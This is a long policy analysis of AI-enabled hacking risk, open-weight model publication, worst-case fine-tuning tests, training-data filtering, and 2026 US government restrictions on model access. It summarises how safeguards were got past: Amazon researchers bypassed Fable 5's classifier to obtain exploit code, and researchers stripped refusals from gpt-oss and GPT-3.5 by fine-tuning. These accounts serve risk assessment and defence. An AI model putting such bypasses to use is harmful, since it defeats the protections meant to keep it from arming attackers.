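Defenders' head start lasts longer against attackers with less money. A rich government may be able to pay for an expensive attack right away, while a small gang has to wait for the price to fall. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year.

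Suppose that building a working attack on some browser costs $200,000 in model use today, and a gang has $2,000. The attack costs $C$ and the gang's budget is $B$, so after $t$ years the cost is $C/13^t$. The gang can afford it when this falls to $B$:

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln 13} = \frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13} \approx 1.8 \text{ years}$$

The average covers tasks with very different rates. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months, a drop of at least 80-fold a year. The table shows the wait at both rates.

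| Cost of the attack relative to the budget | At 13-fold a year | At 80-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 11 months | 6 months |
| 100 times | 22 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 32 months | 19 months |

The calculation assumes that hacking gets cheaper at the same rate as the tasks in Epoch AI's benchmarks, that the trend continues, and that the gang's budget doesn't grow. It also assumes that money is the only obstacle. The gang will wait longer if the cheap models all have good safeguards, and it may not have to wait at all if it can buy stolen access. Lower prices also help defenders, since a company with a fixed budget could run 13 times as many scans a year later.

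Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. At that rate, 22 months would allow more than 40 rounds of repairs. But the programme was only weeks old, and the average presumably covered only flaws that maintainers had already patched. It could not yet have included the slowest repairs, which matter most here.

The backlog is much less reassuring. By November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 open-source flaws that it did not know to be patched, and the dashboard had been gaining about 100 patches a month. At that rate, patching them all would take more than three and a half years, about twice the gang's wait. This probably overstates the danger, because maintainers tend to fix the worst flaws first and some of the unreviewed reports will turn out to be wrong. But it leaves out the flaws Anthropic hasn't reported yet. A patch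 also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious software flaws 30 days after telling the maintainer, down from 90, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. The company will negotiate longer periods for some software, such as critical infrastructure, where fixes are hard to deploy. If rediscovery is as common as Anthropic thinks, a long secret delay protects the public less than it used to. But overworked volunteers may not be able to fix flaws three times as fast, and publishing an unfixed flaw reveals it to every attacker at once.

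There is little public evidence on rediscovery. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600, which Garrity attributed to leaving findings unreported. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as findings that matched another of Anthropic's own, so they don't show that outsiders found the same flaws. Garrity's September check is better evidence, because it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

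Repairs made with Mythos Preview protect best against models of about the same ability. Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a chance to "drain the swamp" before attackers arrived with a follow-on model, but Mozilla's experience suggests that no one model can find every flaw. Mythos Preview found ten times as many flaws in Firefox as the model before it, and a stronger model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed. Developers also keep writing new code with new mistakes. Defenders would therefore need a fresh head start each time a much better model appears.

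Some defences don't have this weakness. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes an Anthropic study that searched 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but had no need to. The developers of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, responded by putting about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in. Those people can't exploit any flaw in that code, including flaws that no model has found yet.

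### Why biology is different

The argument for early access works best for software, because finding a flaw usually shows how to fix it, and the fix costs almost nothing to copy. The human immune system also has weaknesses, but nobody can fix them by sending out an update. COVID-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, yet scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first fully tested vaccines didn't reach the public until that December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and many people refused them.

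Testing is also harder in biology than in computer security. A security team can repeatedly attack a copy of its own network and then discard the copy. A biologist can't safely find out whether a modified virus would spread between people, and even creating the virus in the laboratory would risk an accident.

If defenders used an early model to catalogue possible biological weapons, as Glasswing's partners did with software flaws, they might add more danger than they removed. A list of software flaws loses most of its value to a thief once everyone has installed the patches, but a pathogen's design stays dangerous until people have immunity to it.

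Early access in biology is therefore more useful for defences that work against many pathogens, such as cleaner indoor air, stocks of protective masks, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Most of these need factories, building work or new rules, which a better model can speed up only a little. Biological attackers also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the 13-fold fall in the price of AI does not make any of these 13 times cheaper. These physical limits may make the buffer longer than in software, but governments would need much of the extra time to build the defences.

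## Should the weights of powerful models be published?

Defenders lose much of their head start when somebody publishes the weights of a model with the same abilities, because nobody checks the people who download it. Developers publish weights anyway, partly because honest users can do things with their own copy of a model that they can't do with an account with its supplier.

### What users gain

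A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can use it to summarise patient records without sending them to an AI company. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) counts this among the main attractions of open-weight models, along with the freedom to adapt them. Someone with a copy of the weights can change anything in the model, not just what a supplier's fine-tuning service allows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuning a model for a language that large companies have little commercial reason to support.

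Publishing weights also helps researchers, because some work on how models reach their answers requires access to them. Suppliers of hosted models also regularly retire old versions, and then nobody can repeat an experiment that used one. But the weights alone don't show what data a model was trained on, so researchers can't tell whether it did well on a test because the questions were in that data.

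A customer with a copy of the weights can also keep using a model after its supplier withdraws or restricts access. When Anthropic suspended its strongest models in June 2026, every customer lost them at once. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini write that their security company, Hacktron, tests open models as insurance. They worry about export controls, and even more about a supplier quietly adding restrictions that make a model worse at security work, with nobody outside able to tell why.

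These benefits are smaller for the largest models, because few people can run them. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* calculates that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model published in November 2026, take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Most people who want to use it will rent it from a hosting company. They can switch hosts, but they have to trust whichever one they choose with their data.

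### What the developer gives up

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer see what people do with the model. Kapoor and colleagues note that the developer could ask hosting companies to watch for misuse, but this wouldn't cover anyone who owns enough hardware to run the model. Anyone with the skill can also remove the safeguards built into the published weights and share the altered copy with people who couldn't remove them themselves.

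Once a model's weights are published, its developer can't make users install corrections. If a thousand products contain copies of a flawed open model, each maker has to notice the new version and install it. Honest users can also create new flaws by accident. Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safety training.

Publishing a model's weights can also put other companies' models at risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), attackers may be able to use an open model to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, which would be harder to search directly because of monitoring.

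The main argument for waiting to publish a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them. A developer that only hosts a model today can still publish the weights next year, but once it publishes them, copies will remain even if it goes back to only hosting the model.

### How much risk does publication add?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the relevant risk is marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing technology or closed models, because criminals had search engines and hacking tools long before they had language models. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating marginal risk.

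For example, Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update containing it. An attacker who reads the fix can work out which flaw it closes and attack people who still have the old version.

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would attack, how, and with what resources. Here it is a small criminal gang with a few thousand dollars and an open model.
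2. **Estimate the existing risk.** Skilled attackers have long studied fixes in this way. Without a model, the gang would have to hire one of them.
3. **List the existing defences.** Browsers usually update themselves, so the gang has only a short time in which most users are exposed.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 researchers got GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The public versions of Claude and GPT-6 Astra block exploit writing, so the open model gives the gang something new unless it can get round those blocks or buy resold access.
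5. **Ask how easily defenders could respond.** Mozilla, which makes Firefox, could ship updates sooner or keep fixes private until the update is ready. Either would be far easier than getting GLM-5.3 back.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Epoch AI's researchers are probably better at directing a model than the gang would be, and a working attack still has to find victims and make money.

For this threat, the added risk looks real but manageable, because the defence is fairly cheap and one organisation can put it in place. The risk would be worse for software whose owners take months to update it.

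In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues were less worried about a related threat, the use of open models to find unknown flaws. They judged the added risk low because tools that search for flaws automatically were already common, they knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. They were much more worried about fake sexual images, because open image models let people without any skill make such pictures of a particular person, many had already done so, and good defences were hard to find.

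The method has limits, which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, and it can't cover threats nobody has thought of. Its results also depend on the baseline. If each new open model makes attackers 5% more capable than the previous one did, each release adds little risk, but ten releases make attackers 63% more capable.

### What has changed since 2024

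In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, reviewed the case for restricting open weights. According to Toh and Jain's summary of its report, the agency found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous.

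That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. Kapoor and colleagues had checked seven studies of how people might misuse open models and found that six left out or only partly completed some of the steps. A lack of evidence that open models are dangerous doesn't show that they are safe, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

The NTIA's conclusion no longer describes what models can do. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues could find only dark-web advertisements for tools that might have used open models. By October 2026 an open model could write working browser attacks for the price of a laptop. Supporters of publication can no longer base their case on a lack of dangerous abilities. This doesn't settle whether governments should restrict open weights, since the benefits have grown along with the models.

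### Testing the worst version of a model

Developers used to test an open model by checking whether it refused harmful requests, but that is a poor measure of what an attacker could do after changing it. Before OpenAI published its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the larger one (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

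They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then did what that attacker might do, using OpenAI's own training tools. They made a version of the model that almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it worked on 264 practice challenges.

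They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should also be below that threshold.

In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On a set of outside tests, it roughly matched o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and every version scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not advance it much. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's internal safety group agreed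 that the model had not reached High.

Wallace and colleagues probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, because they didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training. This makes the result more reassuring, but other flaws make it less so. Their training dataset was small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try teaching the model the dangerous biology that OpenAI had kept out of its original training. They also worked for OpenAI, which wanted to publish the model.

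Other developers would do well to copy this test, but few have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that worst-case testing of open models is still uncommon and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. The gpt-oss result also can't be applied to current models. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

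### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If an attacker can undo whatever a developer adds after training, the developer could instead try not to teach the model anything dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology.

O'Brien and colleagues wrote software that looked for suspicious terms in the training text. About 8% of the documents contained at least two. In the strictest version, they removed all of these documents. In another, they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text, and tested them on biology questions as a proxy for knowledge of weapons.

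On the harder form of the test, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When they tried to teach the models the missing material, filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best protections applied after training could withstand. Filtering also survived ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which quickly wore away the other protections, so honest users who fine-tune a filtered model may be less likely to weaken it without noticing.

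But a model that hasn't memorised a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, such as an agent might find with a search engine. Adding another safeguard after training helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because someone who can find the right passage may not need much help from a model. The retraining took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so a rich attacker could do much more of it than the researchers did.

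OpenAI's result with gpt-oss was less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used in training, and the model was about as good at biology as a similar one trained without that cut. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a model can still learn a great deal from half of a large dataset.

More recent work tries to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also pushed the model away from the unwanted knowledge at intervals during training. With a model of 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression did some damage to what the model was supposed to keep, though less in larger models. The experiment suppressed medical knowledge, which illustrates the drawback of the method, since many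 people want a model that knows medicine.

The biggest unknown is whether filtering pretraining data works in the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a hopeful finding by Rathi and Radford that filtering lowers performance more in larger models, but the largest model they tested had 1.8 billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

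Filtering is also harder for hacking than for biology. A model can write good software without knowing any virology, but hacking ability comes largely from skill at coding, which is what most customers pay for. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training. On the company's own hacking test, the published model solved 81% of the problems and an unrestricted version solved 90.5%, so removing the data had an effect but left most of the ability. According to ITHome, a DeepSeek model scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who wanted slightly more hacking ability could have used that model instead.

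*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a closed developer could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users the full one. A developer could also publish the weights of the filtered model and host the full model for people it has vetted. A hospital could then run a private copy of the filtered model, while a virologist who needed the full one would have to apply for access.

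### How far behind are open models?

Keeping a model's weights private delays attackers only until somebody publishes an equally capable model. The value of secrecy depends largely on the length of that delay, which several groups have tried to measure.

Researchers have measured the gap between open and closed models in different ways. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks, and a separate index for cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* explains that Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* summarises the work of the engineer Sebastian Raschka, who takes each open model on its release day and looks for the first closed model that had scored as well. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) covered the UK AI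 Security Institute's estimate of the gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 2 to 6 months |
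| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The private tests are probably the fairest, because developers can train a model, on purpose or by accident, to do well on public questions. The true lag may therefore be longer than the usual figure of four months. The lag is also longer for people with ordinary equipment. Tom's Hardware reports that, on the index Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

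Open models' lag in hacking ability seems to be shrinking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the AI Security Institute had put the lag at six to ten months for most of 2025. If it stays at six or seven months, an open model could match the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, around March 2027.

### What the main developers publish

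Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models on Raschka's index in early December, with 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that the model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. It was further behind in hacking, scoring 74.7 on a test of exploit writing, compared with 91 for Opus 5.5 and 100 for Astra, according to ITHome's table of Moonshot's results.

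Moonshot offered the model through its own app and developer interface on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. It had some chance to notice problems in those twelve days, but it had announced the deadline in advance. The licence lets people use, alter and share the model. Its two main conditions concern money and credit. Large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display Kimi's name.

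Z.AI has gone further in writing down how it thinks such decisions should work. It developed the framework by Tse and colleagues together with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety. The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if somebody strips out the safeguards, so the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The developer should release the model in stages, or keep it to vetted users or hosted access while it considers publication.
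- **Red:** The developer should suspend the release.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because the developer must assume that an expert will draw out its full abilities. They also want developers to test deliberately altered versions of the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

They present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners tested it first, more people then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Epoch AI used the same model to attack Firefox. Z.AI may have known about this ability and judged the added risk acceptable, as the six steps might also suggest. But the case shows how much depends on where a developer draws the line between yellow and green, and Z.AI has built its business on open models. Its co-founder Jie Tang wants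 the most advanced abilities to be open to as many people as possible, according to HeadTopics.

Meta, once the best-known American publisher of open models, now keeps its strongest ones closed. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that on 15 October the company published Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. The release came days after Meta announced its newest closed model, according to TRT Haber's *Meta yeni "açık ağırlıklı" yapay zeka modeli Muse Spark Open'ı tanıttı*. Meta says it gave the open model extra safety training and checked it against release criteria from its own safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

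Publishing a model one step behind Meta's best is a sensible compromise, because attackers who download it don't get the best model's abilities. A longer gap would be even safer, since Meta could first watch how people use the stronger model. Meta also benefits commercially, because customers still have to pay for its best model.

### When does publishing early pay?

Suppose a developer can publish a model's weights now or host the model for six months and publish it then. All the numbers here are invented. Publishing early brings benefits worth 30 units. A serious misuse would cost 1,000 units if the weights are out, but only 200 if the developer can withdraw the model. Let $p$ be the chance that somebody discovers such a misuse during the six months. Publishing early pays only if its benefit is larger than the extra harm it can be expected to cause:

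$$30 > p\,(1000 - 200), \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{30}{800} = 3.75\%$$

The result changes a great deal with the circumstances.

| Situation | Benefit of publishing early | Cost if the weights are out | Cost if hosted | Publish early if $p$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 1,000 | 200 | 3.75% |
| The misuse is ten times as harmful | 30 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.375% |
| The developer is slow to notice misuse | 30 | 1,000 | 600 | 7.5% |
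| People can already download a similar model | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 10% |

In the last case, attackers and honest users can both use the other model, so waiting prevents little harm and publishing brings less benefit. The third case shows that hosting a model is much less useful if its developer doesn't monitor how people use it.

The calculation assumes that misuse is equally likely whether the model is hosted or open. It is probably more likely with open weights, because attackers can work without safeguards or monitoring. If the chance of misuse is 1% for the hosted model, publishing early is worthwhile only if the chance for the open model is below 3.2%.

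The chance that a release leads to serious misuse is too small to measure from experience. Even if 20 similar releases had led to none, the true chance could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). It would take about 79 harmless releases to bring that upper limit below 3.75%, and by then models would be so much stronger that the early releases would be poor evidence about new ones.

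### The best replies on each side

Supporters of publication can accept this arithmetic and argue that the last row of the table is usually the realistic case. If a comparable model will be available within months, withholding one company's weights mostly deprives honest users of them. Supporters also doubt that hosted models are as safe as their suppliers suggest. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its supplier's own fine-tuning service. Restricting open weights would leave that weakness in place and give a few companies more control over what everyone else may do.

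Opponents reply that only a handful of developers publish models near the frontier, so each of them helps to create the baseline of comparable models that the others cite. If Moonshot and Z.AI each waited six months longer to publish, attackers would have to wait longer too. A supplier can also detect an attack made through its own fine-tuning service and close the account, as Toh and Jain note, but nobody can do this for a downloaded copy.

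They can also say that delaying publication would preserve most of the benefits. A hospital that needs privacy can run an older model, and a researcher studying how models work can learn a lot from one. Delay does the most harm when defenders need the newest abilities, as Hacktron's security testers do, although some of them can be given vetted access.

The reply about the baseline is strong against a developer about to publish the first open model with some dangerous ability, but weak against one publishing the fifth. It also works only if the leading open developers all wait, because a company that waits alone loses customers to a rival that publishes anyway. Z.AI's framework, for example, doesn't commit its competitor Moonshot to waiting.

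## How far should governments decide who gets access?

A government can impose the same delay on every AI company it regulates, whereas a company like Z.AI can't make a competitor like Moonshot wait. In 2026 the US government began deciding who could use the strongest American models, although Congress had never passed a law giving it a general power to do so.

### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models".

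The order lets developers take three voluntary steps. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order separately tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models for defence.

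The order's 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model. Its threshold also measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the order.

The order's section on frontier models ends with a clause stating that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, but the clause doesn't affect powers that officials have under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so if the government kept a model for 31 days, the developer could not sue under the order over the extra day.

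### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after Trump signed the order. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own staff.

The export rules define a foreign person as someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A German engineer in California on a work visa would need a licence, but a German colleague with a green card would not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

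The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the move and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that on 26 June the department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. According to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and restrict Mythos 5 to approved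 US organisations. Mythos 5 therefore remained restricted under a private agreement after the legal requirement ended.

### Did the evidence justify the directive?

The directive followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so its report was harder to dismiss than one from a hostile rival.

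Making the administration's case, David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, said that the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The Atlantic Council cites an unnamed White House official who told Politico that the administration had spent hours begging Anthropic to cooperate and turned to export controls only when that failed.

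Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a very different account. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which involved asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, and that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known. It argued that if governments recalled models over a bypass like this, no leading developer could release anything.

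Anthropic then tested the claim that the bypass was dangerous. It found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't have got from one of the other models.

Anthropic was judging its own product, but independent experts largely agreed. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that he found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. More than a hundred security leaders made a similar point in an open letter. In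 Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos explained that Amazon had been testing the classifier in front of the model and had found ways past it.

Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing unit, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive.

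A short pause to investigate would still have been defensible. On that Friday evening, officials could not be sure how far Amazon's technique would go. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 behind stricter safeguards, so a mild bypass might have led to a serious one. The UK's AI Security Institute had already made some progress towards a universal jailbreak.

However, the directive didn't match that concern. American criminals can use a jailbreak as easily as foreign criminals can, and the directive stopped Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. It also covered Mythos 5, which only selected defenders could use. The way around Fable's classifiers created no new danger from Mythos 5, yet the defenders lost their best tool for two weeks. Unless the government holds stronger, unpublished evidence, the directive was much broader than the facts justified.

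The shutdown did lead to concessions. Besides training a stricter classifier, Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that the government could test both before a broad release. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years. The promises are useful, but they don't show that the shutdown was necessary, since Anthropic was already cooperating on tests before the launch.

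### The preview of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the government intervened with Anthropic, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A person familiar with the talks said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

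OpenAI opened the GPT-5.6 preview to about 20 customers on 26 June. The company had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) more mildly described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

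OpenAI judged the model to be below its Critical threshold for hacking. The model had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working exploit without help. OpenAI accepted the restriction as the quickest route to a general release, but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

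The preview weakens the theory that the government acted against Fable 5 only to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms, because OpenAI had accepted those terms and was restricted too. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a legal order after launching a model that officials had helped to test. OpenAI also knew what had happened to Anthropic, so its agreement to the request is weak evidence that the process was voluntary.

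### The unpublished framework

The executive order gave officials until 1 August to design the review process. They met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that the administration briefed a handful of companies in person and told them it would not publish the framework, which worried firms that hadn't been invited.

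People who attended the briefings described parts of the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting, a source complained that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they made one.

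The framework leaves out open-weight models. A voluntary American process could hardly bind the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI, but it could include Meta, which publishes weights in the United States. If the government reviews only hosted models, which their suppliers can withdraw, it will miss the models that nobody can recall after release.

Outsiders have learned little since. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and received 132 pages in September, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

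In June, White House officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. It's harder to see why the public can't know which abilities trigger a review or how long a review takes.

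OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". Companies don't have to say whether they took part, and neither they nor the government has to publish the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviews find problems the developers missed.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Export law covers information as well as goods. If a company shows a controlled design to a foreign engineer in California, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, even though nothing has crossed a border. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

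Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence and takes effect immediately. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reported that the letter cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other covers military-intelligence uses in a defined group of countries. The second provision fits the directive badly, because the directive applied to people from every country, including US allies, and didn't name a military use.

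Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might have been trying to control:

| What the government controls | How well export law fits | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Well, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign staff who can reach the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Arguably, if an answer helps someone develop a controlled item | Foreign users who ask for them |
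| Any use of the hosted model | Poorly, because users never receive the model | All foreign users |

The directive reached the third group. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls. The department also said in 2016 that a technology does not count as released just because someone could access it. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing law didn't cover it.

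The government's best answer is that distillation might make access to a model's answers amount to access to the technology. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of laborious copying therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make access to a model's answers a deemed export.

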